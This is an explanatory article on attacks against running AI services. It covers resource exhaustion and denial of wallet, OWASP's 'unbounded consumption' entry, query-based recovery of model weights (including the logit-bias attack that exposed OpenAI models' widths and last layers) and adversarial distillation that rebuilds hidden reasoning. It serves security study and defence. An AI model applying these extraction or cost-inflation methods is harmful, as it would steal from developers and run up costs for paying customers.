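# Attacks on Running AI Services: Model Theft, Resource Exhaustion and Denial of Wallet

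## How a deployed model is served, and what an attacker can take or spend

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing to set its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights. To deploy the model, a company loads the weights onto servers with graphics processors (GPUs) and lets people and other programs send requests over the internet. Inference is the work of answering those requests.

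Anyone with an account can query a deployed model. Each answer reveals some information about the model and uses computing time that somebody pays for. Attackers have used this access to copy models, overload servers and run up other people's bills. The weights are also on the servers while the model runs, so an intruder who gets far enough inside can copy them.

A single request may involve several parties, and an attack can hurt one of them without affecting another. The developer trained the model. The provider runs it, and is often the same company. A customer has an account with the provider, often to build an application that uses the model. The end user types into that application and may not know which model it uses.

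### The path of a request

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service chatbot on a hosted model. When a shopper types a question, the shop's software adds its own standing instructions, the conversation so far and perhaps some pages of a product manual. It sends all of this to the provider as the prompt, along with an API key, a long secret string that identifies the shop's account. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program calls another.) The provider's software checks that the key is valid and that the account is within its limits, then passes the request on. The provider usually asks for no other proof of identity, so anyone with a copy of the key can spend from the shop's account.

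A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. A common word is typically one token and a rare word several. The model processes text as tokens, and most services charge by the token.

Next the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, in a single pass through its layers. This phase is called prefill. For every token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key (unrelated to the API key) and a value, which the model uses to relate later tokens to earlier ones. The server stores these lists in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation each time it generates a token.

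Writing the reply is slower than reading the prompt because the model generates only one token per pass. At the end of each pass, it produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a score for how well that token would continue the text. Software turns the logits into probabilities and picks one token, usually with some randomness. The model then runs again on the new token, using the KV cache for context, and produces the next set of logits. This loop, called decode, continues until the software picks a special stop token or the reply reaches a length cap. The provider can't know in advance when the stop token will come, so it accepts each request without knowing how much computation it will need. A family of attacks exploits this by delaying the stop token.

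Most services return only the generated text. Some also return probabilities for the few most likely tokens, which developers use to measure the model's confidence. An attacker can learn more about the model's weights from these probabilities than from the text alone.

Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Providers commonly withhold this reasoning or show only a summary, partly because competitors could use it to train their own models. It still takes computing time, and customers pay for it. *Thinking tokens are the new denial of wallet attack surface* (daily.dev) describes services that charge the same rate for these hidden tokens as for visible output. The reasoning can be much longer than the question warrants. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, point to reasoning models that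 write long, repetitive deliberations over sums as simple as 2+3.

Finally, the provider sends the reply to the shop's software, often piece by piece as the model generates it. The provider also counts the input and output tokens and adds the charge to the shop's account.

### How much arithmetic a token takes

As a rule of thumb, a model with N active parameters (weights) needs about 2N arithmetic operations for each token it reads or writes, because it multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a running sum. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its blocks of weights for each token, so it can hold far more weights than it uses at each step.

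*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) gives realistic figures for an example. A usage study by OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many different models, found that the average request in late 2025 had about 5,400 tokens of prompt and 600 tokens of reply. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 200 billion operations per token, or about 1.2 quadrillion (1.2 × 10^15) for all 6,000 tokens. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 1.2 seconds to do this if it were never idle.

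The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with those before it. The computation this takes per token rises with the length of the text. The omission hardly matters for short texts. According to Cankaya, attention takes as much arithmetic as the feed-forward blocks, the other main component of each layer, when the text's length in tokens is roughly three times the model's internal width. That is about 25,000 tokens for a model with a width of 8,192, unless it uses a form of attention that needs less computation. An attacker who sends very long prompts therefore causes more computation than 2N per token.

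### Why requests share a machine

Processing the prompt takes nine-tenths of the arithmetic in the average request above, but generating the reply can take most of the time. This is because the model processes the whole prompt in one pass but needs a separate pass for each token of the reply. In each of those passes, the GPU has to fetch the weights from its memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic for a single token.

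Providers deal with this by batching, that is, by running many customers' requests through the model together so that one fetch of the weights serves them all. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the simplest version of the calculation. For a model that fits on one GPU, with short texts and every weight in use, the time for each writing step is

time per step = the larger of (p × N / B) and (2 × N × b / C)

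where p is the number of bytes per weight, N the number of weights, B the bytes that the GPU can fetch per second, b the number of requests in the batch and C the operations that the GPU can perform per second. The first term is the time to fetch the weights and the second is the time to do the arithmetic.

A model with 30 billion two-byte weights might run on a GPU that fetches 3 trillion bytes and performs 10^15 operations a second, round figures close to those of Nvidia's H100. At each step, fetching the weights takes 20 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one request takes 0.06 milliseconds. A GPU serving a single customer would therefore spend nearly all its time waiting for memory. With about 330 requests in the batch, the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching. Each step still takes 20 milliseconds but produces about 330 tokens instead of one, so the GPU time per token falls by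 a factor of about 330. Beyond that size, a larger batch slows every request without reducing the GPU time per token.

Real servers often cannot reach the ideal batch size because each request needs its own KV cache, which grows with every token and must fit in the same memory as the weights. *GAUSS* (Bharadwaj, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report on predicting how such servers behave, identifies memory capacity rather than computing power as the limit on how many requests can share a GPU.

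The batch also changes constantly. Early systems assembled a fixed batch and admitted no new requests until its longest reply finished, which left the places of shorter requests empty. Bharadwaj and colleagues recount that a system called Orca introduced continuous batching, the method now in general use. After every token step, finished requests leave the batch and waiting ones take their places. This keeps the hardware busy, but it also means that low prices and quick replies depend on the other requests in the batch being of reasonable length. A request that holds a lot of memory for a long time keeps other users' requests waiting in the queue.

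### Four targets

An attacker can target the model's weights, the behaviour those weights produce, the servers' capacity, and the money of whoever pays for the service.

| Target | Access the attacker needs | Who bears the harm | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A way into the computers that hold the file, by break-in or through an insider | The developer, and the public if the model has dangerous abilities | The model itself, to run or alter without payment or supervision |
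| Behaviour | One or more accounts, and enough queries to collect training data | The developer | A student model with some of the original's abilities, at a fraction of the cost of developing them |
| Computing capacity | An account, or a way to plant text that the model will read | Other users, who wait or get errors, and the provider | Disruption of the service |
| Money | A public application that passes requests to a paid model, or a stolen API key | Whoever pays for the account | Damage to the victim or, with a stolen key, free use and something to resell |

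These targets overlap somewhat. Parameter recovery, in which an attacker works out some of the weights from the model's answers, aims at the first target with the access of the second. Capacity and money overlap more, since the same compute-heavy request can use up either one. If a provider has a fixed number of GPUs, a flood of such requests causes delays. If the victim rents computing power that expands automatically with demand, the service stays up but the victim pays for the extra computation. Security researchers call this second outcome denial of wallet, by analogy with denial of service, the older term for knocking a system offline.

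A service can run out of capacity without being attacked. Zhang and colleagues cite the launch of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, when heavy traffic and reasoning that took more computation than planned used up the available capacity and interrupted the service. Users see slow replies and outages whatever the cause, so an operator cannot tell from the overload alone whether it was deliberate.

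### OWASP's "unbounded consumption"

The best-known catalogue of these weaknesses comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. Many companies use its "Top 10" lists as a checklist for securing software. Each edition of the catalogue has treated the four targets differently.

The list that OWASP (2023) published in October divided these attacks between two entries. "Model Denial of Service", in fourth place, covered requests that consume exceptional amounts of resources. OWASP already mentioned high bills for the host as well as worse service for other users. In one of its scenarios, the attacker needs no account, only a passage on a web page that makes an AI tool fetch page after page. "Model Theft", in tenth place, covered every way of acquiring someone else's model. Its examples included a break-in at the company's model repository, a leak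 by a disgruntled employee, and collecting the model's answers to train an imitation.

For the 2025 edition, OWASP replaced both with a single entry in tenth place, "Unbounded Consumption". When it announced the list, OWASP (2024) described the entry as denial of service expanded to include resource management and unexpected costs. Scott Clinton, a co-leader of the project, told the software-security company ReversingLabs that the change reflected the financial and capacity problems people faced as their applications grew. His account explains why the new entry emphasizes cost, but not why it also covers copying a model.

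OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* gives the reason. Disrupting a service, draining its owner's funds and cloning a model's behaviour "all depend on a common class of security vulnerability", namely an application that lets users run excessive and uncontrolled inferences. OWASP therefore classifies the attacks by the defect in the system, while the table above classifies them by the attacker's goal. OWASP's approach is useful to engineers because quotas, limits on input size, timeouts and monitoring for unusual usage all belong at the point where requests enter the system, and each can hinder more than one of the three attacks.

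The grouping fits copying less well than it fits the other two attacks. A company that trains a student model on another model's answers may pay full price for each one, and its traffic may look no heavier than a large legitimate customer's. The provider earns money on every query, and its servers can handle the load. The developer objects to how the answers are used, and a cap on consumption can slow the copying but cannot detect it.

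The grouping is misleading for theft of the weight file, because copying a file requires no queries. In March 2023, for example, somebody put the weights of LLaMA online after Meta had shared the model with approved researchers, and no limit on requests would have prevented it. OWASP's 2023 list cited press coverage of that leak under Model Theft. The 2025 entry gives seven examples of the weakness, and neither the repository break-in nor the disgruntled employee is among them. In the only example that mentions harvesting weights, the attacker exploits the model's input filtering to reach a side channel, an indirect leak of information. Yet OWASP kept several of the old remedies, including strict access controls on model repositories and a central inventory of models in use. These measures are sensible, but the entry no longer describes the threat they address, so a team that worked from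 the examples could easily conclude that rate limits protect its weights.

OWASP released the next edition in August 2026, and unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the entry still includes cloning. For this edition, OWASP checked its members' views against 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners' votes still carry three-quarters of the weight, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the list by the security vendor Invicti. The rise is therefore better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how often these attacks succeed.

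The content of the entry also changed. Invicti describes a shift from denial of service to cost asymmetry, where an attacker can cause very expensive computation while spending almost nothing. OWASP now lists stolen credentials as one means of attack. It also calls for spending caps and controls that count tokens, because a request limit counts a one-line question the same as a 100,000-token document. Cost asymmetry describes attacks on capacity and money well, but it fits distillation poorly when the copier pays list price, and it doesn't apply to an intruder who copies the weights from a server's disk.

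## Recovering a model's parameters by querying it

An attacker can recover a model's parameters by querying it because each answer comes from a calculation in which the weights are the unknowns. For the simplest models, this takes a few dozen queries and school algebra. For small neural networks, it can take millions of queries and usually requires very precise outputs. For large commercial language models, researchers have recovered at most the last layer.

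### Solving for the weights of a simple model

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports attacks on models hosted on commercial prediction services. The simplest target was logistic regression, which turns d input numbers into the probability of a "yes". The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant β, and converts the total t into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). An attacker who sees p can calculate t = ln(p/(1 − p)), so each query gives one linear equation in the weights and β. There are d weights and one constant to find, so d + 1 queries are enough, provided that none of the equations can be derived from the others.

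With two inputs, three queries suffice:

| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + β = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + β = −0.5 |

The weights are w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The attacker can now compute the answer to any further query without paying for it.

Tramèr and colleagues trained the target models in their own accounts so they could compare the copies with the originals. For two-class logistic regressions, they needed 41 queries on average. On Amazon's service, they used 650 queries over 70 seconds to copy a larger model that recognised handwritten digits, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. A neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters was harder to copy because its equations have no direct solution. They fitted the parameters numerically,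 and with 11,125 queries the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs.

A service can make model theft harder by returning only the predicted class, without a probability. Tramèr and colleagues could still reach over 99% agreement with the original model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### Exact copies and similar ones

An attacker cannot always recover the original weights, even with unlimited queries, because different weights can produce identical answers. In many neural networks, each unit, or neuron, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last step is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. Doubling such a neuron's constant and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights,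 also leaves the output unchanged.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four kinds of copy. An exact copy has the same weights as the original. A functionally equivalent copy may have different weights but gives the same output for every input, which is the most that queries alone can achieve. A high-fidelity copy matches the original's outputs, including its mistakes, on the inputs the attacker cares about. A high-accuracy copy only has to do the task well.

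An attacker who wants an equivalent copy has to calculate the model's weights. Training a new model on the original's answers, as the next section describes, produces only a similar one. Jagielski and colleagues gave a hypothetical attacker every advantage, including the original's exact training set of clothing images. The copies still agreed with the original on only about 93.4% of test images, because random choices during training led to different models.

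### Recovering ReLU networks from changes of slope

An attacker can calculate a ReLU network's parameters from its responses to queries. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network's output changes linearly with its input. The slope changes only at inputs where a neuron switches between zero and a positive value, which researchers call critical points.

To find critical points, the attacker varies the input along a line and looks for bends in the output. At each bend, the attacker varies one input number at a time and measures how much the slope changes. That change equals the neuron's weight on that input multiplied by the neuron's effect on the output. If the slope changes by 6 for the first input and by 3 for the second, the first weight must be twice the second, because the neuron's effect on the output is the same in both cases. The overall scale remains unknown but doesn't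 matter, for the reason given above. The attacker must also find out on which side of the bend the neuron is active, which takes further queries that raise and lower this neuron's value while keeping the other neurons' values constant.

Jagielski and colleagues used this method on networks with 16 to 512 neurons in a single hidden layer, the layer between input and output. When tested on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, copies of the smaller networks matched the originals on every image, and copies of the larger ones disagreed with the originals on two.

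In deeper networks, neurons in every layer cause bends, and the attacker cannot see which layer a bend came from. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) solves this by calculating candidate weights at many bends as if each came from the first layer. Bends from the same first-layer neuron give the same weights, while those from deeper neurons give inconsistent results. Once the first layer is known, the attacker can calculate its output for any input and repeat the procedure on the next layer. An error of about one part in a million in the first layer grew to one in ten thousand in the second, enough to make the third unrecoverable, so the researchers added a step that refines each layer before moving on.

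"Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" describes an attack that recovered a network of about 100,000 parameters with roughly 3 million queries in under an hour. The copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most 3 × 10⁻⁸. That network had one hidden layer, and the deepest network recovered had three but only 1,110 parameters. The attack required the attacker to know the network's layout, submit any numbers as input, and receive outputs calculated in 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than the arithmetic most deployed models use.

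Later work has relaxed several of these conditions. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) explains why earlier attacks failed beyond the third hidden layer and reports the first complete recovery of substantially deeper networks in polynomial time, which grows as a power of the network's size rather than exponentially. Rounding errors remained the main obstacle. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) covers networks that use a variant of ReLU. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops the requirement that the attacker know the network's layout.

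Other researchers have attacked models that return only the name of the winning class. The first such attack took exponential time and worked only on limited models, while a later one took polynomial time, according to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) then sped up the slowest step by several orders of magnitude. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) used class names alone to recover image classifiers with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of random inputs.

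This is progress, since returning only a class name used to look like a strong defence, but the targets are still tiny. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026), a study of extraction through hardware measurements, reports that the polynomial-time query attacks still depend on high-precision arithmetic and small or simple networks. They did not apply to the larger image models that the study targeted, which ran in 16-bit arithmetic.

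*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists further obstacles to recovering language models. A prompt consists of whole tokens, so the attacker cannot change the input by a tiny amount and measure the slope. Production models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, as well as attention and other components that the method cannot handle. They are also orders of magnitude larger than any network recovered this way, and their APIs return numbers with limited precision.

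### The last layer of a language model

Carlini and colleagues avoided these obstacles by starting from the other end. A language model's last step is an ordinary matrix multiplication,

z = Wh

where h is the hidden vector, the list of numbers that the rest of the model has computed for the current text, and z is the list of logits. The length of h is the model's width. The matrix W has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each entry of h. The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of logits. In Meta's LLaMA models, for example, it has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

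An attacker can use this difference in length to find the width. Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two, and two prompts produce the logits (1, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1, −1). Every other answer is then a combination of these two. A third prompt might produce (3, 2, 5, 4), which is three times the first list plus twice the second. However many answers the attacker collects, only two are independent, so the table of answers has rank two, which equals the width.

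To measure a real model's width, the attacker sends more prompts than the largest plausible width and stores the logits for each prompt as a column of a matrix Q. Singular value decomposition then factors Q as UΣVᵀ. The singular values, on the diagonal of Σ, measure how much the logits vary in each independent direction. With perfect arithmetic, the number of non-zero singular values would equal the width. Rounding makes the remaining values tiny instead of zero, so the attacker looks for the largest proportional drop between consecutive values.

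On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came within one place of the correct position. The researchers' width estimates were off by at most one for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 instead of 768, and on inspection they found that the model made almost no use of the other 11 directions.

The same decomposition yields the layer itself, up to a linear transformation. Since Q = WH, where H holds the hidden vectors, which the attacker never sees, the product UΣ (without its negligible columns) equals WG for some unknown square matrix G. This calculation cannot determine G from logits alone, because (WG)(G⁻¹h) equals Wh. The attacker therefore knows how the rows of W relate to each other but not the coordinates used by the rest of the model.

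In principle, an attacker can narrow this down. Most language models normalise the hidden vector just before the last layer, which places it on a sphere, and W then stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid. Finding the ellipsoid leaves only a rotation (or reflection) undetermined. Carlini and colleagues did this for a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, but large models require too many queries for this to be practical. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) estimates that a typical API would require on the order of the width cubed, or around 70 billion queries for a width of 4,096.

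### Getting the logits out of an API

No production service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned full logits, but some returned logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities, for the five most likely tokens. These services also offered a setting called logit bias, which lets customers add a number they choose to the logits of particular tokens. Developers use it to ban words or keep a reply within a fixed format.

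Together, these two features expose every logit. The attacker adds a large bias B to a token i that would normally be far down the list, which pushes it into the top five. The most likely token, R, serves as a reference. If the API returns logprobs yᵢ and y_R, then

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

because a logprob is a logit minus a quantity that is the same for every token, and the subtraction removes it. Each query covers four tokens besides the reference. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries for each prompt. Finding the width is cheaper, since the attacker needs only slightly more tokens per prompt than the model is wide.

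OpenAI gave the researchers permission to try this on five models that it offered on 1 January 2024.

| OpenAI model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the full layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

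OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage. After they chose the best-fitting G, the typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for randomly initialised weights in their tests on open models. The check against the true values makes this unusually strong evidence for an attack on a commercial system.

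Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of outputs from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since designers often choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would make the measurement too high. From that width they inferred roughly 7 billion active parameters. Both numbers are much less certain than the widths OpenAI confirmed, because the raw measurement exceeded 4,096 by more than 500 and models of the same width can differ in depth.

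Finlayson and colleagues also saw a benefit for customers, which they thought outweighed the harm to providers. The set of logits a model can produce identifies it almost like a fingerprint, so a customer could use it to detect an unannounced change of model.

### The API fixes and what still leaks

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the logprobs it returned. This blocked the method above but left a slower one. With randomness turned off, the attacker can raise a token's bias until the model picks that token, and the bias needed shows how far the token's logit was below the highest one. The researchers' best version of this search took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the blocked method. Removing logit bias would stop the search but would also take the feature away from customers who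 use it. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of its uses.

Accounts of what providers have allowed since then differ. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI API that still offered logit bias and the logprob of the top token, enough to recover other logprobs by repeated search. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (October 2025) says OpenAI was the only major commercial provider giving access to logprobs, and only for a handful of models. But *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models as exposing scores for the top 20 tokens. Without logit bias, 20 scores per prompt are far too few for the 2024 attack, and *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026)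 reports that major providers have removed or restricted logit bias.

That last paper also presents a method for estimating a model's width, depth and parameter count without using logit bias, so a provider that removes the logit bias setting may still reveal the size of its model. The method does not recover any weights.

Hiding every probability may not be enough where logit bias remains available. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) describes an attack that exploits how computers round numbers. In exact arithmetic, adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing an attacker can see, so earlier attacks recovered only differences between logits. But the gaps between the numbers a computer can represent widen as the numbers get larger, so the result of adding a bias depends slightly on a logit's absolute size. This can change which token the model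 chooses. Under stated assumptions about the arithmetic and the range of the logits, at most 52 queries reveal a pair of logits exactly. In a separate experiment, Chen and Gong used only the chosen tokens to extract the whole last layer of a small model, again up to an invertible transformation. Subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias prevents the rounding leak, but an attacker can still measure the differences between logits.

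Providers can also disturb the logits, but the model's answers have to remain useful. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768 by adding random directions too weak to affect its predictions noticeably. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes spoiling the rank estimate with changes borrowed from watermarking, which marks a model's text statistically.

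### How much of a frontier model this has yielded

Published attacks of this kind have extracted production weights only from ada and babbage, two small models that OpenAI has since retired. None has recovered any weights from a frontier model. The closest result is the width of two GPT-3.5 models, a single number for each.

Even the complete last layer holds only a small share of a large model's weights. In LLaMA-7B it has 131 million weights (32,000 × 4,096), about 2% of the total, and in LLaMA-65B the share is 0.4%. An attacker cannot run the model with that layer alone, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it.

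They also saw no obvious way to reach the layer below, because the computation there is no longer linear. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) adds that many different settings of that layer's parameters produce the same logits, so even perfect answers would leave much of the layer undetermined.

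## Training a copy on the model's answers

A copier doesn't need a language model's weights to obtain its abilities. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely do this to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. Distillation without permission from the teacher's owner is called adversarial distillation, and it usually breaks the terms of use. The technical steps are much the same with or without permission.

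### From prompts to a trained student

The copier first chooses prompts, which largely determine what the student will learn. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) explains that a developer can target specific skills through the content and number of its prompts. Someone who wants mathematical ability, for example, sends hard mathematics problems. Suitable questions are easy to find in public collections such as OpenThoughts-114k, which has about 114,000 examples from mathematics, science, programming and logic.

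A script then sends the prompts through the API and stores each reply. This can be cheap. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) puts the price of 10,000 replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini at $173.28, or less than two cents each.

Next the copier filters out wrong answers, refusals and replies that stop halfway, which would teach the student undesirable behaviour. The copier can check the answer to a mathematics problem against a known solution, and can run a program to see whether it works. It can also adjust how much each example counts in training. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) analyses distillation as a contest between a teacher that has to stay useful and a student that adapts to the teacher by giving more weight to the most valuable examples.

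The last step is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. The student can be an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so the copier doesn't have to pay for the much larger job of teaching it language and general knowledge. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, going through the data three times.

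### The two losses

Fine-tuning needs a loss, a number that measures how far the student is from the teacher. The training software adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. Let P(v) be the probability that the teacher gives to token v at some position in a text, and S(v) the probability that the student gives to the same token. A developer who can see all of the teacher's probabilities can use

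full loss = −Σ P(v) ln S(v)

with the sum taken over every token in the vocabulary, and the results then added up over every position. A developer who has only the teacher's text uses the ordinary next-token loss,

text loss = −ln S(y)

where y is the token that the teacher actually wrote, again added up over every position.

Suppose that the teacher gives "therefore" a probability of 0.7, "so" 0.2 and "hence" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The full loss at this position is about 0.89. The text loss is 0.69 if the teacher picks "therefore", 1.20 if it picks "so" and 1.61 if it picks "hence". These also average 0.89 when weighted by the teacher's probabilities. This is why Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, can say that training on sampled text leads to the same objective as training on the full probabilities. The text loss is noisier, so the copier needs more text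 to get an equally reliable signal.

An API customer can make full use of only the text loss, because the other loss requires a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, far more than the short lists that some services return. The teacher's owner can use both. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, notes in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that authorised distillation may draw on the teacher's probabilities or internal states, while adversarial distillation often has only the outputs.

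### The teacher as a grader

A copier can also train the student with reinforcement learning, in which the student writes its own answers, each answer receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. To get the scores, the copier can send the student's answers to the teacher and ask it to grade them. The teacher returns the scores as ordinary text, so any API customer can collect them.

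Grading helps with a weakness of plain imitation. A student trained only on the teacher's text sees only the situations the teacher gets into. Lu explains that if the student makes an early mistake the teacher would never make, it moves further and further from anything in its training data, and that the problem is worst in long answers. Reinforcement learning trains the student on its own attempts, including its mistakes. But a single mark for a whole answer carries little information. If the student answers 21 and is marked wrong, the mark doesn't show whether the error was in the order of operations or in the arithmetic.

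In Lu's own method, on-policy distillation, the teacher scores every token of the student's attempt. This gives far more feedback per answer, but the scores come from the probabilities the teacher assigns to the student's text, so the method does not work with a service that returns only text.

The Frontier Model Forum lists two methods that need only text from the teacher. A copier can ask the teacher to grade answers and explain its grades in detail, then train the student on the explanations, which contain much of the reasoning behind the grades. Or the copier can train a third model, a discriminator, to distinguish the teacher's replies from the student's, and reward the student whenever the discriminator fails. Legitimate developers also use language models as graders, so grading requests are hard to recognise as copying.

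### Style and ability

In 2023 there was good reason to doubt that training on a model's answers copied much of its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found the results competitive with ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed that the fine-tuned models closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the training data did not cover well. In Lu's summary, a student model learns its teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its factual accuracy.

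Later student models learned from reasoning as well as answers. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The student model outperformed o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on competition mathematics.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation for the difference. A final answer contains only the teacher's conclusion, so the student has to work out how to reach it. A reasoning trace shows how the teacher broke the problem up and what it deduced at each stage, and the student can learn to imitate these steps directly through next-token training. The paper also cites work in which distillation led the student to correct solutions it had previously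 been unlikely to find.

The two findings conflict less than they may seem to. A thousand examples are too few to teach a model mathematics, so the s1 student must already have contained most of the knowledge it needed. Training gave it a way to use that knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues tested smaller and weaker models on a broad range of tasks, where missing knowledge is a bigger obstacle, so a change of method helps less.

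The choice of test also affects how good a copy looks. DeepSeek made a 1.5-billion-parameter student from its own reasoning model, R1, with full access to R1's reasoning. According to Zhang and colleagues, this student scores 81.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, against 91.6% for R1. On JEEBench, which uses questions from an Indian engineering entrance examination, it scores 32.6% against 87.1%. A student this small may lack the capacity to do better, but anyone who looked only at MATH500 would overestimate how close the copy is to R1.

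Good results are easier to get on a narrow skill. *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B*, by Together AI, which sells training services, describes an open model that replied in Thai when asked for Lao. After distillation from a stronger model, it reached 93% of that model's score on Lao translation without losing its ability in Thai.

### Rebuilding reasoning from answers

Zhang and colleagues tested how well hiding a model's reasoning protects its abilities from being copied. They trained an inversion model that takes a question and its answer and writes a plausible line of reasoning from one to the other.

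To train the inversion model, the researchers needed examples with visible reasoning, which they took from an open model they call the surrogate. The surrogate answered 10,000 public questions. A second model condensed each piece of reasoning into a summary like those OpenAI shows its customers, and the inversion model learned to reconstruct the full reasoning from the question, the summary and the answer. The researchers then asked GPT-5.4 mini, which returns only summaries and answers, 10,000 different questions and used the inversion model to generate the missing reasoning. They fine-tuned a student model on this synthetic reasoning followed by GPT-5.4 mini's answers.

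The table gives the percentage of problems that one student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved after different kinds of training. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The researchers used two surrogates, R1 and the 1.5-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek made from it.

| Training material | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 0.8 |
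| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| R1's own reasoning and answers | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 |
| Synthetic reasoning, with R1 as surrogate | 76.0 | 43.7 | 28.9 |
| The small model's own reasoning and answers | 63.2 | 19.7 | 22.9 |
| Synthetic reasoning, with the small model as surrogate | 73.2 | 31.6 | 25.6 |

Panfilov and colleagues quote a rise on MATH500 from 68.4% with answers alone to 76.0% with synthetic reasoning. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because training on answers alone had made the student worse. The gain over the untrained student is 4.8 points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had already optimised it for this benchmark, which would leave little room for improvement. The gain on JEEBench is larger, from 28.3% to 43.7%.

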